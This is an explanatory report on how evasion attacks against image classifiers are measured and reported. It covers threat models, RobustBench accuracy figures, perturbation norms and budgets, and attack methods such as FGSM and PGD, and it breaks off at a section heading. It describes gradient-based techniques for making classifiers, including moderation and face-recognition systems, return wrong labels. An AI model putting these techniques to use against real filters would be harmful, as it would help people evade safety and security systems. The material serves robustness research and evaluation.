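# Adversarial robustness of deployed image classifiers: how evasion results are measured and reported

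## What an evasion result on an image classifier claims

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". In an evasion attack, someone alters the picture given to a trained classifier, but not the classifier itself, so that it returns a wrong label. An evasion result is a measure of how often this worked on a set of test pictures. Online platforms use classifiers to catch banned images, and browser filters use them to recognise phishing pages by their look. Cars use them to read traffic signs, police and car parks to read licence plates, and border gates and phones to match faces. In each case someone may gain from a wrong answer, so the operator wants to know how hard it is to cause one.

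### From pixels to class scores

To a classifier a picture is a list of numbers. The field's standard test bed, CIFAR-10, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Each is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, which researchers usually divide by 255. That makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear functions, and ends with one raw score z per class. A last step, the softmax, turns the ten raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

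p(class c) = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_10)]

The classifier outputs the class with the largest p. Only the order of the scores affects the label, so an attacker can get a cat labeled as a dog by making the dog score higher than the cat score, even if the image is not a convincing dog.

Training sets a network's weights, the multipliers inside it. For each training picture, a computer calculates the gradient, which is how a slight change in each weight would change the error, and then shifts the weights to reduce the error. The same calculation can be done for the pixels while the weights stay fixed. It then shows whether to raise or lower each of the picture's 3,072 numbers to increase the error. Most attacks by someone with full access to a network start from this calculation.

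### Where the finding came from

Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* at a conference in 2013 and put it online in 2017. They came from computer security, where spammers had long disguised words to get past filters, and their main target was a detector that counted keywords in PDF files to find malicious ones. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal tends to corrupt the file. With the detector set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, an attacker who knew it fully needed only 5 to 10 additions to get malicious files past a linear classifier almost every time. The paper also applies the attack to an image of a handwritten 3, changing its grey levels until a linear classifier classified it as a 7, although the result looked only faintly like a 7.

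Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* to describe an effect they found in deep networks. For an image x and a wrong label l of their choice, they looked for the smallest change r, measured by its Euclidean length, such that the classifier's output f(x + r) was l and every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for a realistic network, so they approximated the solution with a numerical optimiser. On AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, they made changes that the eye hardly notices to correctly recognised pictures, and the network then labelled them all "ostrich". They report finding such a change for every sample on every network they studied.

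In their comparison on handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on a scale where black and white lie 1 apart) left the digits barely readable, yet the classifier was still right 51% of the time. Deliberate changes with a size of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. A classifier can thus get many heavily degraded images right and still fail on images with much smaller changes chosen to cause errors, so an operator can learn little about evasion from a test with random noise. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) includes this distinction in its definition of adversarial examples, which requires the changes to be small but intentionally worst-case.

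### The threat model

Whether an attack succeeded depends on the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what the attacker wanted, knew and was allowed to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness tends to be either trivially false or impossible to refute. If the attacker may change the image in any way, no classifier is robust, because the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. If the claim doesn't specify which changes are allowed, anyone defending it can dismiss every successful attack as breaking the rules.

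*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the two usual goals of an attack. With C for the classifier, y for the true label and x_adv for the altered image, an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, C(x_adv) ≠ y, and a targeted attack succeeds if it outputs one chosen wrong class y*, C(x_adv) = y*. (Security researchers also call these goals "error-generic" and "error-specific", the terms in *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field by Biggio and Roli.) Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the untargeted goal is easier. Which goal matters depends on the use. Someone trying to pass a face-recognition camera unrecognised can be given any wrong name, whereas an impostor needs a particular one. For a filter with only two answers, block or allow, the two goals are the same.

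Attackers' knowledge of a classifier varies more than the common labels suggest. In white-box attacks the attacker has full access to the model's internals, and in black-box attacks at most to its outputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that papers have used these terms, along with "grey-box" and "no-box", for slightly different settings, so it is safer to list what the attacker has. Biggio and colleagues had already drawn up such a list: some or all of the training data, how the system represents its inputs, the type of learning algorithm, the trained model itself, and the labels the system returns for inputs the attacker chooses. These distinctions can matter less than a defender hopes. In the PDF experiment, an attacker who lacked the trained model but built a substitute from 100 labelled files did only slightly worse than one with full knowledge.

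The last part is the set of permitted changes, usually written Δ. For images, researchers mostly allow every change δ whose size in some norm stays below a budget ε. This is mathematically convenient but does not always match a real attacker's constraints. The PDF attacker could add content but never remove it, and a person who tampers with a road sign cannot set individual pixels.

### Three measures and a conversion

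Take n test images x_i with true labels y_i, and write f for the classifier's answer.

Clean accuracy A = share of the n images with f(x_i) = y_i

Robust accuracy R = share of the n images with f(x_i + δ) = y_i for every δ in Δ

The permitted changes include making no change, so an image that the classifier gets wrong without modification counts against R as well as A. R can therefore never exceed A.

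The attack success rate comes in two versions, and authors do not always announce which one they use:

Success over all images = 1 − R

Success over images classified correctly before the attack = (A − R) / A

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate over the whole dataset. Many other studies sensibly leave out images the classifier misclassified before any attack, because nobody needs to attack them.

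The most widely cited values of A and R are on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that applies one standard suite of attacks, AutoAttack, to models from many papers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set out its rules in *RobustBench*, a 2021 conference paper. They started the leaderboard because later attacks kept showing that published defences were less robust than reported. The maintainers evaluate the models themselves and list any lower figure from another attack in a separate column. The attacker has full knowledge of the model. For CIFAR-10, the main table allows each colour value to change by at most 8 of its 255 steps, written ε = 8/255. The rules exclude models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation while they classify, because such designs often weaken standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust. The ranking therefore covers only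 defences whose robustness standard attacks can measure.

In the copy of 2 April 2026, the top row is a large network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), trained on attacked images, most of them synthetic. Its clean accuracy is 93.68% and its robust accuracy is 73.71%. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the network got 9,368 right before the attack and 7,371 after it. Under attack it was wrong on 2,629 images, or 26.29%, but 632 of those were already wrong before the attack. The attack overturned the other 1,997, which is 21.3% of the 9,368 images the network had classified correctly. Both 26.29% and 21.3% correctly describe the same experiment, and either could appear in a press release as "the attack success rate".

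The five-point difference matters because elsewhere in the same table the choice of denominator changes which model looks better. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two.

| Row in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Wrong under attack, all images | Overturned, of those first correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 26.29% | 21.3% |
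| 10 (WideResNet-28-10) | 92.44% | 67.31% | 32.69% | 27.2% |
| 92 (5-layer network) | 44.73% | 32.64% | 67.36% | 27.0% |
| 99 (no defence) | 94.78% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows that the small network in row 92 is marginally harder to attack than the one in row 10, but the small network also misclassifies more than half of all unaltered images. A success rate over correctly classified images leaves out the ones the classifier already gets wrong, so it makes a classifier with low clean accuracy look more robust than it is. Readers can correct for this only if the report also gives clean accuracy.

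Clean accuracy is worth examining separately because robust models give up some of it, and that loss affects operators every day, whether or not anyone attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones and finds that the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. That classifier makes about 50 mistakes on clean images, while the top robust entry makes 632.

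The top of the RobustBench table has hardly changed recently. Around the end of 2020, the first-place model scored 65.87%. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the Bartoldson model as number one, and in July Bunzel counted 98 robust models in the main CIFAR-10 table, none published after 2024. The table alone doesn't show whether defences stopped improving or their makers stopped submitting them. Researchers still use RobustBench, and in September *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) called it the reference benchmark.

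### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy requires the classifier to be correct for every δ in Δ, but no attack tries every δ. Even if each colour value can change only in whole steps, by up to 8 in either direction, it has up to 17 possible settings, so an image with 3,072 colour values has up to about 10^3,780 possible versions. Croce and colleagues point out that computing exact robust accuracy is intractable in general, and NP-hard (no known method stays fast as the problem grows) even for single-layer networks.

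If an attack finds a picture within the budget that the classifier gets wrong, it proves that the classifier is not robust on the original image, and anyone can check this by running the classifier once. If the attack finds nothing, either no such picture exists or the search missed it, and the evaluation counts the image as "robust" in both cases. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) therefore calls measured robustness an upper bound on true robustness, because a stronger attack, perhaps one not yet invented, could lower the measured figure but not raise it.

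This mattered in the PDF experiment, where neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the other classifiers. Biggio and colleagues traced the apparent robustness to flat regions in the network's output, where the gradient is close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, evasion succeeded far more often against the same networks. RobustBench has corrected entries for related reasons; the figure in its second row fell from 75.28% to 73.10% after a further attack.

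A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof, called a certificate, that no permitted change alters the classifier's answer on a given image. The small network in row 92 has certificates for 32.24% of the test images, and it still classified 32.64% correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. RobustBench lists no lower bound for the top entry, so its true robust accuracy may be 73.71% or well below.

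Another objection is that some of the 2,629 counted errors are not errors. The definition assumes that a permitted change never alters what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 label the altered images that their network misclassified. They kept an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly or one person did so with high confidence, and 727 images failed this test. Some had become unclear, and others plainly showed an object of the wrong class. Excluding them raises the score to 7,371 of 9,273, or 79.49%. This is a rough estimate, because there were only three human judges, all from the team that built the model. The adjusted figure also cannot be compared with other rows of the table, because the attack makes new altered images for every model. Still, the result suggests that a perfect score under these rules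 may be neither possible nor desirable.

### What 73.71% leaves open

Someone who runs a real filter needs to know more than this number. It covers only shifts of up to 8/255 in each pixel, so it does not measure robustness to shifts twice that size or to a sticker on the photographed object. The reader also needs to know how much effort the attack used, whether a more patient attacker would have got further, and whether anyone checked that the search worked on this model and had not stalled, as the first search on the PDF networks did. The choice of test images matters too. The leaderboard uses all 10,000, whereas *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* evaluated the same model on a fixed quarter of them to save computing time, and its accuracies were about half a point higher. Finally, the system tested was a bare network that received exact pixel values from an attacker who knew every weight,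 so it is unclear how far the figure carries over to a moderation service behind a query interface or to a camera above a road.

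## The perturbation budget

RobustBench's top score of 73.71% was measured with a perturbation budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. A budget of 8/255 in the ℓ2 norm would allow a far smaller change, and how much smaller depends on the image size.

### Four norms on a four-pixel image

A norm turns a list of changes into one size. For a change δ with entries δ_1 to δ_d, *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the general formula:

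‖δ‖_p = (|δ_1|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p)

The ℓp norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes when p = 1 and their Euclidean length when p = 2. As p grows, the largest change accounts for more of the norm, and ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change. ℓ0 is defined differently, as the number of entries that changed.

Our example is a grey image with pixel values 50, 120, 200 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 255, which we alter in three ways.

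| Name | Change to the four pixels | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | +8, −8, +8, +8 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| Single | 0, 0, +16, 0 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Uneven | 0, +24, 0, −8 | 2 | 32 | 25.3 | 24 |

"Spread" and "single" are equally large in ℓ2, while "spread" and "uneven" are equally large in ℓ1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 permits only "spread", and an ℓ0 budget of 1 permits only "single". Researchers call the set of all images within ε of the original a norm ball, and its shape depends on the norm. In colour images, the ℓ0 count also depends on whether the evaluator counts whole pixels or the three colour values in each.

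Changes to a photograph can be the same size in one norm and very different in another. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) added a cap on the change to any one colour value to three attacks that work within an ℓ1 budget. Their targets included an ordinary network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared capped and uncapped changes of nearly the same ℓ1 size on the same pictures. For one attack, the largest change to any colour value in a picture had a median of 0.457 without the cap (about 117 of the 255 levels) and 0.016 with it (4 levels). The capped attack still succeeded 95% as often as the uncapped one. A reader who knows only the ℓ1 budget therefore cannot tell whether an attack made large changes to a few colour values or small changes to many.

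### Pixel scale, image size and rounding

Dividing pixel values by 255 also divides a perturbation's ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms by 255, so "8" in one paper and "0.0314" in another can be the same budget. Many networks also rescale their inputs by subtracting an average from each colour value and dividing by a standard deviation, which is easier to overlook. If that deviation is 0.25, an attack that applies a budget of 0.0314 to the rescaled values changes the original image by only 2 levels. Shirian and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the rescaling as part of the classifier and measuring every change on the raw image.

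Image size has no effect on ℓ∞, but ℓ1 and ℓ2 grow with the number of values that change. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the budgets below as customary for AutoAttack. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how far each colour value could move if the attacker spread the change evenly, assuming ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Data | Norm | Customary budget | Even change per colour value, in levels of 255 |
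|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 12 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ1 | 40 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 4 |

Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.03137 × √3072 = 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But that ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change one colour value by 127 levels, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so a result in one norm does not bound the result in the other. The table shows that an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 on ImageNet is slightly tighter per value than 0.5 on CIFAR-10, although the number is six times as large. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* accounts for this by dividing the ℓ2 length by √d, where d is the number of colour values, because its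 ImageNet networks take inputs of different sizes.

Rounding the budget can also affect results. Seven entries in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table used a budget of 0.031 instead of 8/255. That is 7.9 levels, but an 8-bit image file stores only whole levels, so a saved image can change by at most 7 levels per pixel value. AutoAttack works with unrounded numbers, so on the leaderboard the budget is only about 1% smaller, but even that can change a model's rank. Row 68 scored 52.86% at 0.031 and row 69 scored 52.84% at 8/255, a difference of two images in 10,000. The network in row 68 loses 35 points of accuracy over its 7.9 levels, about 4.5 points per level on average. At that rate, the missing tenth of a level would lower its score by roughly 0.4 points, so a test at the full 8/255 would probably put row 68 below row 69.

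### Where the customary budgets came from

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) traces the argument for ℓ∞ to Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper, which reasoned that digital devices round each value and so cannot register a change below some threshold. The 2016 paper calls the choice of ℓ∞ "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", because what people notice also depends on how many pixels change. Rounding is a good reason to disregard changes smaller than one intensity level, but it does not explain a budget of eight levels.

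Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gave another reason to use ℓ∞. Under a useful norm, a picture should be closer to a noisy copy of itself than to a picture of something else. Among handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, he found a 3 and a 7 that differ in only 63 of the 784 pixels, and a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart in ℓ2. In ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, such pairs are closer than a digit and a copy with uniform noise. In ℓ∞, they are 1.0 and 0.996 apart, at or near the maximum. He added that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better in other examples.

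These arguments support the choice of a norm but don't determine the size of the budget. In 2019 *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* listed intended budgets of 8/255 for two leading CIFAR-10 defences, 2/255 for another, and 16/255 for three ImageNet defences. Its own ℓ2 tests on CIFAR-10 used 1.0, twice the usual value today. Once well-known defences have scores at 8/255, later authors have a practical reason to use the same budget, so that they can compare results.

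*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to use the smaller budget for ImageNet. The team compared their own defence with two others. At 16/255, all three had a robust accuracy below 8%, and the attacked images appeared to contain parts of objects from other classes laid over the original. The team suspected that this budget was too large for the problem. At 4/255, robust accuracy ranged from 38.9% to 47.0%. The smaller budget also favoured their method, which ranked first at 4/255 and last at 16/255, but their observation about the images does not depend on that ranking.

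Tests with human viewers support 4/255 better than 8/255 as a budget for changes people don't notice. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and altered pictures on a scale from 1 (no visible difference) to 3 (visible and annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for changes of up to 8/255 and rose above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), which concerns protective noise on face photographs, used 30 pairs of high-resolution pictures per budget. Participants chose from three answers, so guessing would be wrong two times in three. They were wrong 65.0% of the time at 4/255, 39.2% at 8/255 and 11.7% at 16/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) showed its 330 survey participants a picture altered by 8/255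 as the example of a highly perturbed one.

These viewers mostly compared the two versions directly, and at least the face photographs were far larger than CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixels. On images as small as CIFAR-10's, people may notice less, or may stop recognizing the object at a smaller perturbation. On this evidence, 8/255 is near the border of visibility, so the common description of such changes as imperceptible is too strong.

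A budget based on what viewers still recognise can be too large. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) found that 349 people judging altered digits could still read the great majority. Its attack succeeded on about 97% of digits while changing at most 14.29% of the pixels, or 112 of 784. Goodfellow's 3 and 7 differ in 63 pixels, so a budget of 112 is enough to turn one genuine digit into another, even if this attack seldom did so.

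The perturbation budget doesn't describe what an attacker can do. Someone who uploads a file can set every pixel to any value, so for them the 8/255 limit is only a rule of the test.

### From one budget to a curve

Most of the attacks discussed so far take ε as given and look for any change within that limit that causes an error. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and its result is the size of that change. The 2013 search by Szegedy and colleagues was a minimum-norm attack.

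One such attack, which Scionis and colleagues adapted from a component of AutoAttack, keeps a trial radius for each image. It sets the first radius by using the gradient to estimate the distance to the nearest misclassified input. If a step fools the classifier, the attack records the change and shrinks the radius towards the size of the smallest successful change so far. If a step fails, the attack widens the radius. The steps become shorter as the search continues, and the attack finally returns the smallest change that worked.

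Write d(x) for the size of that change, with d(x) = 0 for an image the classifier already gets wrong. The robustness curve is then

ρ(ε) = share of the images with d(x) > ε

Suppose an attack on five images finds distances of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 14 levels. The image at distance 0 is already misclassified, so clean accuracy is 80%. Robust accuracy is 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and zero at 14/255. This single run gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. A fixed-budget attack needs either a new run for every point or a search for the smallest ε that works on each image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* used such a search to draw its curves. The measured curve is an upper bound, as is any single measured robust accuracy, because an attack may miss the smallest change that works.

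Some papers report only the median of d(x), which is the budget at which the curve passes 50%. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, an iterative attack needed a median change of 0.030 against the PGD-AT defence and 0.037 against TRADES. At a budget of 8/255, or 0.0314, slightly under half of the images should therefore withstand the attack with PGD-AT and more than half with TRADES. The measured figures were 48.3% and 56.8%.

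TRADES is the better defence on either summary, and it still led at ε = 0.05, but the order had reversed at ε = 0.15. An ε of 0.15 is 38 levels, a change anyone would notice. The reversal therefore hardly matters to someone worried about subtle tampering, though it does matter for a general claim that TRADES is "more robust".

### Thirty defences at every budget

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues examined how often such reversals occur. They tested 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences on 1,000 images each, in all four norms. They assembled one set of attacks per norm from seven minimum-norm attacks, using 17 of the defences to choose the attacks and the other 13 to check the choice. They kept the smallest change that any attack in the set found for each image. The largest sets were allowed 12,000 queries per image, counting forward and backward passes.

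At the customary budgets, these sets matched or beat AutoAttack on 29 of the 30 defences in ℓ2 and on 20 in ℓ1. On one ImageNet network, they cut ℓ2 robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. In ℓ∞ they matched or beat AutoAttack on only 13 defences, so AutoAttack remains a slightly stronger test at its own budget for the most cited leaderboards, which use ℓ∞.

The accuracy curves of two defences can cross as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for ℓ∞ leads one trained for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together by 70.3% to 58.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but falls behind it at larger budgets. Across AutoAttack rankings at ten different budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two in ℓ∞. Part of this movement is expected, because at very small budgets any such ranking approaches a ranking by clean accuracy, and defences differ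 in how much clean accuracy they gave up.

To rank defences without picking an ε, the team proposes the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For each image they take the largest distance that any defence in the pool achieved. Together these distances describe an imaginary defence, the "defense frontier", that is as good on every image as the best real one. Then

DOI = area under the defence's robustness curve / area under the frontier's curve

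The area under a robustness curve equals the average of d(x) over all images. In the five-image example, it is (0 + 3 + 6 + 9 + 14) / 5 = 6.4 levels. The DOI is therefore a defence's average distance as a share of the frontier's. An image whose classification takes 14 levels to change counts more than four times as much as one that takes 3. The index removes the need to choose a single budget, but it gives substantial weight to large budgets, which may change what the picture shows.

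The ranking of networks depends on the summary measure. The ImageNet network with the best ℓ∞ robust accuracy at 4/255, 54.1%, ranks fourth by DOI, so its curve must cross those of the three networks ranked above it. The paper mentions just one ℓ∞ pair whose order changes only beyond the customary budget, but its tables point to more crossings than its text describes.

Differences between norms are larger still. The table shows the DOI, in percent, of four CIFAR-10 defences.

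| Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 |
| ℓ1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 |
| ℓ0 | 72.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 |

The network in the top row, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, ranks first of 20 in ℓ∞ but between 13th and 16th in the other norms. At the customary budgets, it correctly classifies 66.7% of the images under ℓ∞ attacks, 62.7% under ℓ2 attacks and only 7.8% under ℓ1 attacks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* found that training against ℓ∞ attacks also protects against ℓ2 attacks. These results narrow that finding, since the protection carries over to ℓ2 at a budget of 0.5 but largely disappears in ℓ1.

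Every DOI depends on the pools of defences and attacks behind it. Adding a stronger defence raises the frontier and lowers every existing score, but the existing defences keep their order because they share a denominator. Changing the pool of attacks can also change the order. The pool contains only white-box attacks that follow gradients, so the measured distances would be too large for a defence with misleading gradients. That would raise the defence's own score and could, through the frontier, lower the others. Results also depend on the software. Cinà and colleagues measured how close attacks come to the best result of all attacks tested, and on CIFAR-10 the same attack scored 90.9% in one code library and 26% in another. Scionis and colleagues respond by keeping their pool fixed and publishing it, and six of their eight rankings kept the same order whether the attacks had 4,000, 8,000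 or 12,000 queries.

The curves are perhaps more useful than the index. Extra queries can only lower a curve, so an evaluator can reject a new defence early if its curve after a run with few queries is already below an established defence's curve after a full run. Where the curves cross, the choice depends on which budgets matter for the intended use, as the team also advises.

### The dispute over norm balls

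One objection is that closeness in such a norm is not the same as visual similarity, a point for which Shirian and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Sharif and colleagues. Cropping a photograph by two pixels and stretching it back leaves it looking the same to most people, but can change pixel values along sharp edges by far more than 8 levels. An 8-level budget excludes that change but allows fine grain over a clear sky, which people notice.

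The ball can also contain changes that alter what the picture shows. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), which defends one classifier design against published attacks, gives examples within 8/255 in which an attack turned a house into a road and the sea into a mountain. It reports that successful attacks "not infrequently" changed what people saw in this way, but gives no count. Of the errors that Bartoldson and colleagues' network made under attack, 28% were on altered pictures that failed their human check.

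The remaining objection is that attackers may not need to keep their changes small. Shirian and colleagues point to a 2018 paper in which Gilmer and colleagues questioned norm balls as a model of security. A small change is useful to an attacker only if somebody will compare the picture with its original or find it suspicious. Someone who posts a banned picture wants its audience to recognise the content, and may not care that it has a border, a filter or a line of text across it. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 could still fail on all three kinds of change.

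Defenders of norm balls can concede most of this. Goodfellow says norms are convenient to implement and to study mathematically, and Shirian and colleagues grant that the convention makes results reproducible and comparable. Anyone can check whether an altered image is within the budget by subtracting the original from it. On this view, the ball is a minimum test. Realistic attackers have more freedom than it allows, so a classifier that fails inside the ball cannot be considered secure outside it.

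Failing the usual minimum test is good evidence that a classifier is not robust, provided the budget is too small to change the image's true label. That is doubtful at 16/255 on ImageNet and, after the human check, not entirely safe at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of robustness. The network with 66.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks did about as well as any in its pool, but its accuracy was only 7.8% under ℓ1 attacks.

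### Similarity scores as a substitute

Some researchers measure changes with scores designed to follow human vision, and some tests of moderation filters set their limit this way. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of two images. With μ for the average brightness of a window, σ² for its variance and σ_xy for the covariance of the two windows,

SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + c_1)(2σ_xy + c_2)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c_1)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c_2)]

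The constants, usually c_1 = 0.0001 and c_2 = 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1, prevent division by values near zero. Identical windows score 1.

Perturbations of the same size in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ can have very different structural similarity (SSIM) scores. Brightening every pixel of a mid-grey window by 8/255 gives an SSIM of about 0.998. A fine pattern of +8/255 and −8/255 changes gives about 0.99 on a richly textured window, where pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale, and about 0.48 on a perfectly flat window, such as clear sky. Of these three changes, only the pattern on the sky is easy to see.

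MS-SSIM, a multi-scale version of SSIM, repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the pictures and combines the results. Fine patterns largely average out in the smaller copies, so MS-SSIM tends to penalise them less than SSIM does. Two newer measures, LPIPS and DISTS, feed both pictures to a trained neural network and compare its internal activations. On both measures, a score of 0 means no difference.

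*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average SSIM of 0.892 and an average LPIPS of 0.067 for attacks at 8/255. For comparison, resaving the picture as a high-quality JPEG gave an LPIPS of 0.006, and a two-pixel crop with resizing gave 0.074. An LPIPS limit loose enough to accept the harmless crop would also accept the average attack. The paper describes the changes as small but does not claim they are invisible, since close inspection reveals them on a minority of pictures.

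Similarity scores add information about perturbations within a norm budget. When Shirian and colleagues capped the largest change made by one ℓ1 attack at 4/255 on ImageNet, the median LPIPS fell by 68% and the median DISTS by 62%, a difference the ℓ1 budget does not measure. They interpret this as lower measured distortion and do not infer that people would overlook the changes.

The scores have drawbacks as a replacement for norms. The evaluator still has to choose a threshold, and with LPIPS or DISTS the result also depends on which network is used to compare the images. Those networks may have adversarial examples too, so an attacker who optimises against the score might find a change that counts as small under the score but looks large to people. A similarity limit also keeps the assumption that the attacker must stay close to the original. For someone posting a banned picture, a more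 fitting limit would be whether the audience can still recognise it, which an evaluator would have to test by asking people.

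## Steps, restarts and queries

A perturbation budget defines which altered images are allowed, but an attack tests only a tiny fraction of them. Which ones it tests depends on the number and size of its steps, its starting point and the quantity it is designed to increase. These settings can matter as much as the budget. At the same ε, one network discussed below has a robust accuracy of 70.6% after a short search and 5.0% after a long one.

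### A single step

Most attacks try to increase the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p(y), where p(y) is the softmax value of the true class. L is close to 0 when the network is sure of the right answer and grows as p(y) falls. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the sign of each entry in ∇L, the gradient of this loss for the pixels, and moves every colour value by the full budget in that direction:

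x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

In a targeted attack, the attacker instead calculates the loss for the desired wrong class and subtracts the step.

The argument for the method starts with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the n colour values. If the weights have an average size m, this step changes the score by ε·m·n, because every small change pushes the score the same way. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel out, and if the weights are similar in size, they typically change the score by only about ε·m·√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the deliberate step therefore changes the score about 55 times as much, which helps explain why tests with random noise reveal so little about evasion.

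Deep networks are not linear, so the gradient at the original picture may point the wrong way once the pixels have changed by a few levels. On handwritten digits, training on images from the fast gradient sign method cut one type of network's error under that same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but this result doesn't show how the network would do against a longer search. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the method was designed to be fast, not to produce the best possible adversarial example. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, advises against using the method as the only test, since many defences stop it almost completely.

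### Many steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

x_(t+1) = Π[x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y))]

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves an image outside the budget back to the nearest allowed one. In ℓ∞ the projection clips each colour value to within ε of the original. In ℓ2 it shrinks the whole change until its length is ε. The attack must also clip every value to between 0 and 255 to keep the image valid.

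Suppose ε is 8 levels and α is 2. A colour value of 120 whose gradient stays positive moves to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and the projection then holds it there. A value of 250 moves to 252 and 254 and stops at 255, the maximum pixel value, before using the full budget.

Four steps are therefore enough to reach the edge of the budget from the original image. The allowed range is 16 levels wide, so a value that starts at the wrong edge needs eight steps to cross it. Ten steps of 2 levels are enough for either. Ten steps of half a level move a value by 5 levels at most and never reach the outer third of the budget, though a paper might call both attacks "PGD-10". Very long steps also have a drawback, because at α = 16 levels plain PGD moves colour values from one edge to the other and tests almost nothing in between.

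### Adversarial logit pairing

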